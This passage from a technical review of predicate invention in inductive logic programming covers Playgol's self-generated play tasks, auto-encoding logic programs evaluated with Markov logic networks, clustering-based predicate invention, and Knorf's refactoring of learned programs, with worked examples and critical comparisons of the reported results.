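n ln p > (n − k) ln(p + c)

This condition is sufficient but slightly too strict. It leaves out the term for the choice of metarules, which also favours the shorter program.

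The robot has six actions (up, down, left, right, grab and drop), so p = 6. Take a task that needs five clauses without play. The left side is then 5 ln 6, or about 8.96. With 30 new predicates there are 36 symbols, and ln 36 is about 3.58. Three clauses would give 10.75 on the right, which is too much, and two give 7.17, so the program must shrink to two clauses. With 1,000 new predicates, ln 1,006 is about 6.91, and only a one-clause program meets the condition. For the same task, the break-even points are:

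| Clauses needed after play | Most new predicates for which the condition holds |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 2 | 82 |
| 1 | 7,769 |

Saving a single clause therefore justifies adding almost no predicates to the vocabulary, but the learner can handle thousands of extra predicates if it only has to join two old programs to solve each new task.

Play reduces the search much more than it reduces the number of examples needed. Suppose there are two metarules with at most two conditions each, and we want an error below 10% with 95% confidence. The bound gives 334 examples for five clauses without play, and 245 for one clause with 1,006 symbols after play. The maximum number of programs falls from about 1.5 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10⁹, a factor of more than 7,000.

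Lin and colleagues found this pattern in their running times across 85 train-and-test cases. Dependent learning never produced a longer program than learning from scratch, and the more it shortened the program, the more time it tended to save. Learning from scratch was faster only where the two programs had the same or nearly the same length. In a tutorial in *One-shot induction and Bias reformulation*, Muggleton concludes that learning two tasks can take less time than learning only the second, if the first produces subprograms that shorten the program for the second.

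### Two thousand random errands

The robot experiment used 5 by 5 and 6 by 6 grids. Cropper drew 1,000 build tasks at random for each grid and varied the number of play tasks from 0 to 2,000. Playgol had 60 seconds for each task, and Cropper repeated the experiment ten times.

Without play, Playgol is equivalent to Metagol, and it solved 12% of the build tasks on the smaller grid. After 1,000 play tasks, it solved almost all of them. On the larger grid, it solved 7% without play, over 60% after 1,200 play tasks, and nearly all after about 2,000.

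The starting points are low because most tasks don't fit within the limit of five clauses. Two random squares on the smaller grid are 3.2 steps apart on average, so a typical task, which is to walk to the ball, grab it, carry it somewhere, drop it and walk away, takes about 12 actions. Five clauses that each join two conditions can perform only six actions unless some of them repeat. After play, "walk to a ball two squares up and grab it" may be a single predicate.

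The sample bound does not explain this result. Each robot task has one example, and a program counts as correct if it leads from the first state to the second, so there are no new cases on which it could fail. The experiment measures whether Metagol finds a program within five clauses and 60 seconds, which depends on the number of programs to search rather than the number of examples. The theorem also assumes that the new predicates save k clauses. It shows when that saving is worth the larger vocabulary, but not whether random play will find predicates that provide it.

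Even the number of programs probably overstates the cost of useless predicates. Metagol works from the example, so it tries a saved program on the robot's actual position. A program that would walk the robot off the grid, or grab a ball that isn't there, fails immediately, and Metagol never considers the clauses that would have followed it. Cropper (2019), in *Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs*, tested a learner that kept everything it learned from up to 20,000 robot tasks on a 6 by 6 grid. He expected the accumulated predicates to overwhelm it, but its success rate fell by less than one percentage point after 8,000 tasks. The learner could almost always reuse a saved program, and rarely had to write more than two clauses. (In a Lego-building domain, the same learner did get clearly worse.)

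Coming across the test tasks during random practice is unlikely to explain Playgol's success. The smaller robot grid has about 390,000 possible tasks, so 1,000 random draws should include only two or three of the 1,000 build tasks used for testing, yet Playgol solved nearly all of them. Cropper instead uses the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random draws it takes to see every item in a set. Seeing every possible robot task would take about 5 million draws on the smaller grid and 24 million on the larger, thousands of times more than Playgol made. This isn't quite the right comparison, because Playgol would only have to come across the 1,000 build tasks, not every possible task.

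However, the play and build tasks come from the same distribution, so the robot experiment shows that practice helps when it closely resembles the test. A user's real tasks may look nothing like a random sample.

Cropper also tested a version that kept the solutions to play tasks but discarded the predicates that Metagol had invented inside them. This version solved significantly fewer build tasks on both grids (p < 0.001), although the gap closed on the smaller grid after 2,000 play tasks, when both versions solved nearly everything. Some of the useful vocabulary was evidently in the invented predicates, which are shorter than the full solutions and so fit into more new programs.

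### From "22 July,1983" to "JUL"

The second experiment is a harder test of relevance, because the build tasks came from people. Cropper assembled 94 string-editing tasks, partly from the collection of Lin and colleagues and partly from sources such as Excel forums. Each task had ten examples, five for learning and five for testing. Playgol could skip a character, copy it, or write it in upper or lower case, and could check properties such as whether it was a letter or a space.

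In the string domain, a random input and a random output would almost never have a program that connects them, because the operations only pass on characters of the input, in order. Cropper's procedure therefore made up a string of 3 to 20 characters, chose a random program that could run on it, and recorded the output. Playgol received only the two strings. This way, every play task has a solution, but the designer had to do more to create the tasks than in the robot domain, where any two states could form one.

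Accuracy on the test examples rose from 25% without play to almost 37% after 2,000 play tasks. The version that discarded invented predicates again did worse. Cropper attributes the low scores to the 60-second limit and the difficulty of the tasks. If Playgol found no program for a task, all its test examples counted as wrong. The sample bound is relevant to these tasks because they have unseen examples, but it concerns only how well a program generalises, while accuracy also depends on whether Playgol finds a program at all.

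One of the build tasks is to extract the first three letters of a month in capitals, so that "22 July,1983 (35 years old)" becomes "JUL". Playgol learned the program below. (Its own names for the predicates are numbers of tasks, and the descriptive names here are easier to follow.)

```
month(A,B)        :- find_capital(A,C), cap_next_two(C,B).
find_capital(A,B) :- copy_next(A,B), uppercase(B).
find_capital(A,B) :- skip(A,C), find_capital(C,B).
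cap_next_two(A,B) :- cap_next(A,C), mk_uppercase(C,B).
cap_next(A,B)     :- skip(A,C), mk_uppercase(C,B).
copy_next(A,B)    :- skip(A,C), copy(C,B).
```

Only the first clause is new, since the other five were learned during play. Each variable stands for the unread part of the input together with the output so far. The examples suggest that "copy" writes a character without moving past it, while "mk_uppercase" writes the character in uppercase and moves to the next one.

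The two predicates at the bottom use only the original operations. "copy_next" skips one character and copies the next. Playgol learned it from a task that turned `@B4\X;3MjKdyZzC` into `B`. "cap_next" skips one character and writes the next as a capital. Playgol learned it from a task that turned `.f\73\R)` into `F`.

The predicates in the next layer call these. "find_capital" calls "copy_next" and checks that the copied character is a capital. If it isn't, "find_capital" moves forward one character and calls itself. Playgol learned it from a task that turned `I6zihQk-` into `Q`. "cap_next_two" calls "cap_next" and then writes one more capital. Metagol invented it as part of a program that turned `9pfy"ktfbS1v` into `99PF`, where it produced the last two letters.

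Given the date, "find_capital" first copies the second "2", which fails the check. It moves forward and copies the space, which also fails. It then copies the "J" and stops, so the output is "J" and the reading position is still at that letter. "cap_next_two" then skips the "J" and writes "U" for "u" and "L" for "l".

The best argument for saving invented predicates is that a random task with no use of its own can contain a step that real tasks need. For example, part of the program that turns `9pfy"ktfbS1v` into `99PF` turned out to be useful.

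The program also shows that these concepts are rough. *Playgol* describes the predicate called "find_capital" here as skipping to the first uppercase letter, but the predicate never checks the first character of the string, so it produced "Q" rather than "I" in its own play task. On a date written as "July 22, 1983", it would skip the "J" and find no other capital. The three examples Cropper prints for this task all put the day first, so the flaw doesn't affect them.

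Without play, the task seems to need about four clauses, two to move forward to a capital and two to write three capitals in a row. This assumes that "mk_uppercase" leaves capitals unchanged. With the 16 original predicates and four metarules, the formula gives at most 7 × 10¹⁶ programs of that size. If play had added 2,000 predicates, there would be at most 3.3 × 10¹⁰ one-clause programs, about two million times fewer.

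### Choosing what to practise

Cropper lists several open questions in *Playgol*. The theorem does not identify which domains benefit from play. His preliminary work suggested that drawing programs might, since a learner could discover concepts such as a vertical line. He also had no theory of how many play tasks a domain requires, though he observed that the larger grid needed more. He did not know whether the approach works when the set of possible tasks is small.

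Another problem is that accuracy in the string experiments stopped improving as play went on, whereas in the robot domain it kept rising. Cropper suggests that random play tasks may not be relevant enough, and proposes generating tasks that resemble the user's own. The bound also supports using relevant tasks, since each irrelevant solution adds to c without adding to k, which gives the learner a larger vocabulary but no shorter programs.

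Later work on self-made tasks mostly uses language models, and several projects directly address how relevant those tasks are to the real ones. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) comes close to Cropper's proposal. Its model writes programs for ARC, a collection of puzzles about transforming coloured grids. When a program fails, the system runs it on the puzzle's inputs and treats the outputs as the goal of a new puzzle, which the program therefore solves. The new puzzle is related to the original because it has the same inputs and its solution began as an attempt at the original. This method produced 6,000 training items for each of 400 puzzles.

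Another option is to select tasks by difficulty. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model both to propose coding tasks and to solve them. The model attempts each proposed task several times. If it always succeeds or always fails, the proposal gets no reward. Otherwise the reward is one minus the success rate, so a task solved once in eight attempts gets 7/8 and one solved half the time gets 1/2. This formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the model can still sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. Playgol does not filter tasks by difficulty, and allows up to 60 seconds for each attempt whether the task is trivial, useful or impossible.

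The resulting system scored 1.8 percentage points higher on average in mathematics and coding than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. Practice on code also improved the mathematics scores of two versions of the model by 10.9 and 15.2 points. One of the three kinds of task, inferring a program from inputs and outputs, is the same as Playgol's. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) calls this kind the most challenging and notes that each task includes several input-output pairs to identify the program. Playgol's play tasks have only one pair, which many programs fit, but this matters less in play because any program that proves reusable will do.

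Some evidence also suggests that practice should change as the learner improves. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) reports that self-play gave a model a broad ability to learn new tasks from examples in its input, while pretraining on a fixed set of synthetic data did not. From such examples, the self-play model could learn to reverse a string with almost 100% accuracy. Playgol draws its play tasks from a fixed distribution, so they do not adapt to what it has learned.

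In these systems, though, practice changes the weights of a network, which improves the model but doesn't give it a new symbol that a person could read or another program could call. *SkillWeaver* (2025) is closer to Playgol in this respect. It prompts a web-browsing agent to propose skills to practise and to write them as reusable Python functions. The prompt specifies skills that a user might realistically want and that replace several interactions with one call, and it excludes functions that only perform a single click. These instructions direct practice towards relevant skills, which random sampling does not do, but they depend on the language model already having some information about what people do on websites.

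*Self-Supervised Inductive Logic Programming* (Patsantzis, 2025) describes Poker, a system that takes the user's task as given and instead generates extra examples for it, including the negative ones that people normally have to supply. Suppose the positive examples are "10", "1100" and "111000", and the intended rule is "some ones followed by equally many zeros". Without negative examples, "some ones followed by some zeros" fits just as well.

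Poker collects many candidate programs that cover the positive examples and runs them to generate new strings. It assumes each new string is negative and removes every candidate that accepts it. If the remaining candidates still cover the original examples, as they do after "110", Poker keeps the negative label. Otherwise, as can happen after "11110000", it restores the candidates and relabels the string as positive. On six formal languages, Poker learned to accept the right strings and reject the wrong ones once it had generated enough examples, while an otherwise similar system without this ability consistently accepted strings it should have rejected. The program Poker learned for the ones and zeros contains an invented predicate. But all the experiments involve learning grammars, and Patsantzis had to work out the general clause templates by hand because there is no known way to automate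 that step.

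## Auto-encoders made of logic programs

Metagol, POPPI and Playgol keep a new predicate because it helps solve a task, though Playgol may have made up the task itself. A learner can also look for a vocabulary that describes its data more compactly, without any tasks. In deep learning, a common tool for this is the auto-encoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns the input into the values of a hidden layer, and its decoder rebuilds the input from those values. The designer makes the hidden layer too small to hold a copy of the input, or lets only a few of its units be active at once. The network can then rebuild its input well only if the hidden layer captures regularities in the data. Other learners can use the hidden values as features.

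Dumančić, Meert and Blockeel (2016), in *Theory reconstruction*, proposed a logical version of this idea. Three years later, Dumančić, Guns and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Relational Representations with Auto-encoding Logic Programs*, presented a working system. An auto-encoding logic program (ALP) has facts in place of vectors and clauses in place of weights. Its encoding program defines invented predicates in terms of the original ones, and so turns the original facts into "latent" facts. Its decoding program defines the original predicates in terms of the invented ones and turns the latent facts back. If KB is the set of original facts, E the encoder and D the decoder, the reconstruction loss is

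loss = |D(E(KB)) Δ KB|

where Δ picks out the facts that are in one of the two sets but not in both. The loss is therefore the number of original facts that the decoder fails to produce plus the number of false facts that it does produce.

### A family in four facts

Suppose the data say that Ann is the mother of Bob, Cleo and Eve, and that Dan is the father of Bob, Cleo and Finn. That makes six facts. One possible encoder is:

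```
latent1(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
latent2(X,Z) :- father(X,Y), mother(Z,Y).
```

The first latent predicate copies "mother" and has three facts. The second means "has a child with" and has only one, latent2(dan,ann). The decoder is:

```
mother(X,Y) :- latent1(X,Y).
father(X,Y) :- latent2(X,Z), latent1(Z,Y).
```

It rebuilds all three "mother" facts. For "father", it makes Dan the father of all of Ann's children, which is right for Bob and Cleo. But it also produces father(dan,eve), which is not in the data, and it can't produce father(dan,finn), because the data don't include Finn's mother. With one false fact and one missing fact, the loss is 2. An ALP with no clauses would have a loss of 6.

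The program was not asked to learn anything about couples. The predicate it invented works here because two of Ann's three children are also Dan's, a regularity that is only implicit in "mother" and "father".

### Choosing the clauses

An ordinary ILP system such as Aleph can't learn the encoder, because it would need examples of the latent predicates, which don't exist yet. Dumančić and colleagues instead generate a large pool of candidate clauses and have a constraint solver choose among them.

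For the encoder, the system first lists every body that joins original predicates with "and" or "or", up to a maximum length, as long as the conditions share a variable. It gives each body a new latent predicate as its head for every choice of variables to keep. For example, the body mother(X,Y), mother(Y,Z) gives latent predicates over X and Y, over X and Z (the maternal grandmother), and over Y and Z. The system then generates the decoder candidates in the same way, with latent predicates in the bodies.

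This pool grows quickly. With ten original predicates and bodies of exactly two conditions, a crude count that ignores variables gives 10² = 100 encoder bodies. Each defines a latent predicate, so there are 100² = 10,000 decoder bodies. With three conditions per body, there are 1,000 encoder bodies and a billion decoder bodies.

The system therefore removes candidates before the search. If two encoder clauses produce the same facts apart from the name of the predicate, it keeps one. It does the same with decoder clauses that produce the same facts from the same latent predicates. It also removes decoder clauses that produce more false facts than true ones, on the grounds that they add more errors than they repair. This isn't always true, because if another selected clause already produces the same false facts, the removed clause would add no new errors and might still repair some. In the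 experiments, these three steps removed more than half of the candidates.

The solver then has a yes-or-no variable for each remaining clause and tries to minimise the loss. The most important constraint is the bottleneck, which stops the program from simply copying its input. Dumančić and colleagues first tried to limit the total number of latent facts but found this too restrictive, so they limited the average number per latent predicate:

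(Σ wᵢeᵢ) / (Σ eᵢ) ≤ γG

Here eᵢ is 1 if the solver selects encoder clause i and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the number of latent facts that the clause produces, G is the average number of facts per original predicate, and γ is a compression level that the user sets. In the family example, G is 3, so with γ = 0.7 the limit is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Copying both predicates gives an average of 3, which is over the limit. The program above has an average of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is within it.

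A program can get around the limit on the average by adding small predicates. Suppose we copy both original predicates and add "is a mother", which is true only of Ann, and "is a father", which is true only of Dan. The average is (3 + 3 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2, so the program passes. The decoder can use the small predicates as redundant conditions, as in "X is the mother of Y if the copied predicate holds for X and Y, and X is a mother". The loss is 0, so the solver would choose this padded copy over the program that discovers couples, even though the copy has eight latent facts for six original ones. None of the other published constraints seems to rule it out.

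The limit also penalises broad concepts. Dumančić and colleagues illustrate their method with a latent predicate that means "mother or father", the "parent" of the grandparent example. It has four facts, in data where G is 9/5. With γ = 0.7 the limit is 1.26, so "parent" is allowed only if there are at least eleven other latent predicates with one fact each.

The system adds the remaining constraints automatically. If the solver selects a decoder clause, it must also select the encoder clauses that define the latent predicates in that clause. It can't select two clauses when one covers everything the other does. It must also select at least one decoder clause for every original predicate, because otherwise it could favor a predicate with thousands of facts and ignore those with few facts.

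Finding the best selection is infeasible except on tiny problems, so the system uses large neighbourhood search. It takes the best selection found so far, fixes a share of its choices, and runs an exact search over the rest. Then it repeats the process from the best result. Each time, it fixes some of the selected clauses, because good solutions contain only a tiny fraction of the candidates and a random change would probably destroy such a solution.

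### Weighted rules on latent facts

To find out whether the latent facts were useful, Dumančić and colleagues gave them to another learner. The models it learns are Markov logic networks, which are sets of logical rules with weights. A rule such as "friends of smokers smoke" has exceptions, and a weight allows for them. Each complete description x of who smokes and who is friends with whom has the probability

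P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ wᵢnᵢ(x))

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i, nᵢ(x) is the number of cases in which x satisfies the rule, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If the rule about smokers has weight 1.1 and one description satisfies it in one more case than another does, that description is e^1.1, or about three, times as likely, other things being equal. The network can answer questions about any predicate, given facts about the others, so a new vocabulary has to be useful for the whole dataset rather than for one target.

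The experiments compared a network learned from the original facts with one learned from the latent facts. The second network also received the decoder clauses as rules without exceptions, so that it too could make predictions about the original predicates. The same rule learner, BUSL, produced both networks and was limited to rules with at most three literals and three variables. Each test hid the facts for one predicate and had each network predict them from everything else.

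The experiments used four standard datasets: Cora-ER (which citations refer to the same paper), IMDB (films, actors and directors), WebKB (university web pages) and UW-CSE (a computer science department). The main score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as a cut-off moves down a list of all possible facts, ranked by predicted probability. Precision is the share of facts above the cut-off that are true, and recall is the share of true facts that are above it. The area is 1 if every true fact ranks above every false one.

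On Cora-ER, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.68. It rose by about 0.18 on IMDB and WebKB, and by 0.09 on UW-CSE. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random true fact ranks above a random false one, did not change on any dataset. Dumančić and colleagues consider this measure less reliable here because false facts vastly outnumber true ones. The two results are compatible if the improvement was mostly near the top of the ranking.

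Most of the latent representations took less than an hour to learn, and a very few took more than ten hours. These times exclude setting up the constraint problem, which the researchers had not optimised. Answering questions with the Markov logic networks took substantially longer than learning the ALPs.

The latent networks had an advantage over the baseline because the researchers could choose among 12 versions of the representation. They tried encoder and decoder lengths of two and three and compression levels of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and chose the combination by the final network's score on validation data. This is normal practice, but it means the choice of representation did depend on a task. The reconstruction loss would have been a poor way to choose. According to the paper's appendix, a lower loss did not necessarily lead to better predictions, and on Cora-ER the best networks came from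 the representations with the worst losses. Dumančić and colleagues suggest that the lost facts were noise or irrelevant. If so, discarding the right facts matters more than rebuilding as many as possible, and the loss doesn't measure whether the discarded facts were the right ones.

### What the length limit explains

Dumančić and colleagues argue that if both networks have the same limit on rule length and the latent one does better, that is "clear evidence of the benefit of latent representations". But the limit is the same only in a formal sense. A latent predicate can stand for up to three original conditions, so a latent rule with three literals can express as much as nine original literals.

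Cora-ER shows how much this matters. Suppose the data link papers to titles, and we want to say that two papers with matching titles are the same:

```
same_paper(A,B) :- title(A,T), title(B,U), same_title(T,U).
```

This has four literals and four variables, so the baseline can't express it. If the encoder defines latent1(A,U) as "paper A has a title that matches U" and copies the other predicates, the rule fits:

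```
latent3(A,B) :- latent1(A,U), latent2(B,U).
```

Dumančić and colleagues explain the baseline's score of 0.18 the same way, saying that the rules that identify duplicate papers can't be expressed within its limit. They also cite earlier experiments as evidence that the limit doesn't reduce accuracy, but those experiments covered IMDB, UW-CSE and WebKB, not Cora.

Abbreviating long rules is a legitimate use of invention, as it was for "parent", but it would be simpler to keep the original predicates and allow longer rules. Kok and Domingos (2009) had already tried something close to this in *Learning Markov Logic Network Structure via Hypergraph Lifting*. Their learner, LHL, turns chains of connected facts in the data into rules, with up to four literals on Cora and five on the other datasets. They compared it with BUSL, and none of the rules contained an invented predicate. The table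 shows their precision-recall scores beside the gains from ALPs.

| Dataset | BUSL, original to latent predicates | Original predicates, BUSL to LHL |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.18 to 0.68 | 0.17 to 0.87 |
| IMDB | up about 0.18 | 0.47 to 0.69 |
| UW-CSE | up 0.09 | 0.21 to 0.22 |
| WebKB | up about 0.18 | not tested |

The two studies split the data differently, so small differences between their results mean little, but BUSL's scores on Cora are almost the same in both. On Cora, a better learner with the original vocabulary and slightly longer rules seems to gain at least as much as BUSL gains from latent predicates.

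The length limit alone doesn't explain the gap. In a follow-up, *Learning Markov Logic Networks Using Structural Motifs* (2010), Kok and Domingos ran a modified BUSL on Cora with a limit of four literals and then ten. It scored 0.57 both times, because it took the same greedy steps and found the same short rules. BUSL looks only at very short chains of facts, so it would probably have missed the title rule even without the limit. LHL scored 0.95 with the limit of four, and a newer learner called LSM scored 0.98. All these scores are higher than in 2009, at least partly because Kok and Domingos refitted the weights for each question. Even 0.57 may be close to the score of a network with no useful rules, since two systems that hadn't finished after 28 days got exactly the same score.

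ALPs therefore seem to help BUSL on Cora in two ways, by fitting longer rules within the limit and by making them easier for a weak search to find. Dumančić and colleagues used no other rule learner. They tried LSM but found it hard to tune and couldn't get reliable results. They argue that the choice of learner doesn't matter for their question, but the gain from ALPs might be smaller with a better learner. The small gain on UW-CSE may be the most encouraging result, because switching from BUSL to LHL achieved almost nothing there. The latent predicates might be providing something on that dataset that a better search doesn't.

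LHL does use invented concepts, but only while it searches; its final rules don't mention them. It first groups objects that take part in similar facts, then looks for chains between groups rather than individuals. In a university dataset, the groups correspond roughly to professors, students and courses. Without the grouping, LHL scored slightly higher on Cora, 0.91 instead of 0.87, but needed about 247 days of computing time instead of 15 hours.

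### Predicates from clusters

Other systems keep such groups as new predicates. If a learner puts Ann, Bob and Cleo in one cluster, it can add a predicate that is true of only those three. Kok and Domingos (2007), in *Statistical Predicate Invention*, argued that relational data need several clusterings at once. People's coworkers best predict their technical skills, while their friends best predict their hobbies. A single clustering would mix these two kinds of group, so each person should belong to both a work cluster and a friendship cluster.

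Their system, MRC, clusters relations as well as objects, and predicts whether a fact is true from the clusters its relation and objects belong to. If t facts in a combination of clusters are true and f are false, the weight of its rule is log((t + 1)/(f + 1)). For example, if 8 of the 10 possible "advises" links between one cluster of people and another are true, the weight is log(9/3), or about 1.1. MRC keeps splitting clusters while the improvement to the model outweighs a penalty for each new cluster.

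In tests on four datasets, MRC had to predict a tenth of the facts, which were hidden from it. On kinship terms from an Aboriginal Australian community and on a medical vocabulary, it did much better than a system with only one clustering, and on the two smaller datasets it did about equally well. On the kinship data, which cover 104 people and 26 terms, MRC produced an average of 1,044 clusters, whereas learners that invent predicates by searching for rules typically produce only a handful of symbols.

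*Clustering-Based Relational Unsupervised Representation Learning with an Explicit Distributed Representation* (Dumančić and Blockeel, 2016) uses clusters more directly as a new vocabulary. Its system, CUR²LED, clusters both objects and the links between them several times, using different definitions of similarity. One definition compares objects only by their attributes, another only by their links, and a third by a mixture of the two. Every cluster becomes a predicate, and the decision-tree learner TILDE then learns from these predicates instead of the original ones.

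The trees became much smaller. On Hepatitis, a dataset about patients with hepatitis B or C, the best clusters reduced the tree from about 22 nodes to about five and raised its accuracy from 81% to 93%. When the researchers chose the settings on separate data, accuracy still rose from 80% to 89% on Hepatitis and from 79% to 88% on WebKB. On a dataset of terrorist attacks, which has few kinds of links, accuracy fell from 71% to 69%. Trees that used MRC's clusters were usually larger and less accurate. MRC had made several hundred clusters on some datasets, many with only a few members, which gave the tree learner little to generalise from.

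CUR²LED was slow, taking about a week for a full cross-validation on each of three datasets. It also produced many predicates that no single task needs. On IMDB, the vocabulary grew from 5 predicates to between 55 and 75, and the tree shrank from two nodes to one. A follow-up, *Demystifying Relational Latent Representations* (Dumančić and Blockeel, 2017), found that many of the clusters nearly duplicated others and that the system could discard them without losing much accuracy.

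The main difference from ALPs is that a cluster is only a list of members, whereas anyone can read the clause that defines "has a child with". Dumančić and Blockeel therefore describe each cluster by the properties that vary little among its members, keeping those whose standard deviation is at most 0.3 times their mean. On IMDB, the cluster that the tree used contained people who were linked to films and had worked under someone else, which distinguishes actors from directors. The researchers left out the clusters from two medical or chemical datasets, Hepatitis and Mutagenesis, because interpreting them would take extensive expert knowledge, though these were among the datasets where the clusters helped most. They also point out that a cluster, because it is a list, can capture a property that first-order logic can't express.

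### One level of latent predicates

The ALPs in the experiments have a single latent level. The encoder defines each latent predicate only from the original ones, so latent predicates cannot build on each other or call themselves. Clauses have at most three conditions, so each latent predicate can combine at most three original conditions. A second level would raise this limit to nine and a third to 27, which is the kind of growth that made the list-dropping program so short.

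Dumančić, Meert and Blockeel suggested in 2016 treating the latent facts as new data and repeating the procedure, as in stacked neural auto-encoders. The 2019 paper's appendix also sketches recursive ALPs, in which encoder clauses may use latent predicates. It describes them as straightforward in theory but harder to learn, because the solver would have to include a non-recursive case for every recursive clause. Neither paper reports an experiment with more than one level.

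Learning two levels together would take a lot of computation even without recursion. In the earlier count with ten original predicates and two conditions per body, the 100 latent predicates on the first level would give 10,000 on the second level and 100 million decoder bodies. Learning one level at a time would avoid this, because the solver would pass on only a few predicates. But it would select them by reconstruction loss, which predicted usefulness poorly on Cora-ER, and the second level could not recover any fact that the first had lost.

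The clustering systems don't provide a tested alternative. CUR²LED could in principle cluster its own clusters, but Dumančić and Blockeel report no such experiment. MRC went through three to five levels on its datasets, but each level only splits the clusters of the previous level.

The most similar system with real layers is older than ALPs and uses numerical weights. *Lifted Relational Neural Networks* (Šourek, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2015) introduced a system that uses weighted logical rules as a template for a neural network and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. A person could write the rules or a program could learn them. *Stacked Structure Learning for Lifted Relational Neural Networks* (2017) describes an algorithm that learns them in layers. On data about molecules, the first layer groups types of atoms into soft clusters, in which an atom type can belong to several clusters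 to different degrees. Later layers can use the original predicates and those clusters to define latent predicates with more arguments, which the layers above can use in turn. Unlike an ALP, this system learns its latent predicates in order to predict particular target predicates, not to reconstruct the data.

After ALPs, work on logical compression also turned to compressing programs that a learner has already written. Knorf does this, and Cropper and Dumančić present it as taking the idea further.

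## Compressing solved programs into new vocabulary: Knorf and DreamCoder

Every program that Playgol saves enlarges the search for the next one. Cropper measured this effect by having a learner build random Lego structures on a board six squares wide. It could move left or right, place a brick, and check whether it was at either end of the board. The version that kept everything it had learned got substantially worse after 12,000 tasks, and by 20,000 it could solve only about 80% of them.

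Cropper's alternative, Forgetgol, removes duplicates. It unfolds every saved clause, replacing invented predicates with their definitions. If two clauses then have the same conditions, new programs can no longer use one of their head symbols, but the clause stays so that older programs can still call it. Forgetgol solved all the Lego tasks even at 20,000, and learned programs three times as fast as the learner that kept everything. On the robot tasks, where keeping everything had hardly reduced the success rate, Forgetgol was still twice as fast.

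Removing duplicates does nothing when every saved program is different, even if they share most of their conditions. Cropper also tried deleting symbols that, judging by past use, seemed unlikely to be useful enough to justify keeping. This version rarely deleted anything and did no better than keeping everything. Knorf and DreamCoder instead rewrite the saved programs in terms of the parts they share, and each shared part can become a new symbol.

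### Folding a pillar

Dumančić, Guns and Cropper (2020), in *Knowledge Refactoring for Inductive Program Synthesis*, introduced Knorf with an example about building arcades from long and short Lego bricks. This clause builds one pillar:

```
pillar(X,Y,E1,E6) :-
    place(long,X,E1,E2), right(X,Z),
    place(short,Z,E2,E3), place(short,Z,E3,E4), place(short,Z,E4,E5),
    left(Z,Y), place(long,X,E5,E6).
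```

The variables E1 to E6 stand for successive states of the structure. The program places a long brick at X, moves one position to the right, stacks three short bricks there, moves back, and places another long brick. Now suppose that the learner adds a predicate for a stack of three short bricks:

```
ver(X,E1,E4) :-
    place(short,X,E1,E2), place(short,X,E2,E3), place(short,X,E3,E4).
```

One condition can then do the work of three:

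```
pillar(X,Y,E1,E4) :-
    place(long,X,E1,E2), right(X,Z), ver(Z,E2,E3),
    left(Z,Y), place(long,X,E3,E4).
```

Logic programmers call this step folding, the reverse of unfolding. When conditions match the body of a clause, folding replaces them with the head of that clause.

Folding doesn't always make a program smaller. In the example, it shortens the clause from eight literals to six, but the definition of "ver" adds four, for a total of ten. Each use of "ver" saves two literals, so the program gets smaller only from the third use. In general, defining a predicate with b conditions adds b + 1 literals, and each use saves b − 1. A predicate with two conditions therefore needs four uses to make the program smaller, and one with four conditions needs two. The savings can be large when structures share many parts. The two arcades in the example take 29 and 18 bricks, but only 7 and 11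 pieces once pillars and longer horizontal pieces are available.

### Building a hierarchy of candidates

Knorf first unfolds the learner's whole program until only the user's predicates remain. This removes predicates invented earlier, so the learner isn't stuck with bad ones. Knorf then collects candidates for new predicates from the bodies of the clauses. In the experiments, a candidate was any set of two or three conditions connected by shared variables. From a clause with the conditions a(X,Y), b(Y,Z) and c(Z), Knorf could take a and b, b and c, or all three, but not just a and c, because they share no variable.

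Next, Knorf folds the candidates into the program in different ways and collects new candidates from the folded clauses. The new candidates can call the earlier ones, as "pillar" calls "ver". Knorf repeats these two steps until every clause has a single condition. It ends up with several levels of candidate predicates, whereas the auto-encoding logic programs had only one level in their experiments.

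The number of candidates grows quickly. A clause with ten conditions yields up to 45 pairs and 120 triples on the first level alone. Knorf discards candidates that can't make the program smaller, such as "ver" when only two clauses could use it, and passes the rest to a constraint solver. For each original clause, the solver must select a folded version and every predicate it calls, directly or through other predicates. It minimises the number of literals in the selected clauses and definitions, plus a penalty for sets of conditions that still appear in more than one clause. Dumančić and colleagues noticed that the penalty guided the solver to good solutions, although in theory minimising size should remove such repetition anyway.

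Knorf's compression is lossless, unlike that of an auto-encoding logic program. Unfolding the new program must produce exactly the same clauses as unfolding the old one. This is stricter than requiring the two programs to give the same output for every possible input, but nobody can check that in practice.

### Learning from refactored knowledge

To test whether a smaller program is also easier to learn from, Dumančić and colleagues gave Metagol refactored background knowledge. Playgol produced the original knowledge by solving between 200 and 4,000 random tasks. Metagol then had 60 seconds to attempt each target task, using Playgol's unchanged knowledge, Knorf's refactored version, or a version in which a simpler procedure had replaced every repeated set of conditions with a new predicate. Knorf had 90 minutes for each refactoring and could not increase the number of predicates. The researchers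 repeated each experiment ten times.

In the Lego domain, the practice structures were two to four squares wide and the 1,000 target structures were six squares wide. With little background knowledge, refactoring slightly reduced the number of structures Metagol could build. Dumančić and colleagues think this happened because small collections contain little repetition, so Knorf removed predicates Metagol could have used. With 1,000 or more practice tasks, refactoring helped and shortened learning by about 20%. The simpler procedure also saved time but didn't help Metagol solve more tasks when there was a lot of background knowledge.

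The other experiment used 130 real string-editing tasks, such as turning "Alan Turing" into "A.T.". Metagol was more accurate with refactored knowledge at every size, and eventually four times as accurate. Learning took a third less time. (In their abstract, Dumančić and colleagues write that refactoring can halve learning times, but the reductions they report in the results are 20% and a third.)

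The fourfold gain applies to large collections. Without refactoring, Metagol's accuracy fell quickly as the collection grew, but in Cropper's original string experiment, more practice had raised accuracy. The two experiments used different sets of tasks, but Dumančić and colleagues had also switched off the step in which Playgol removes duplicate clauses, so some of Knorf's advantage may come from removing duplicates. They did not compare Knorf with Forgetgol, which only removes duplicates.

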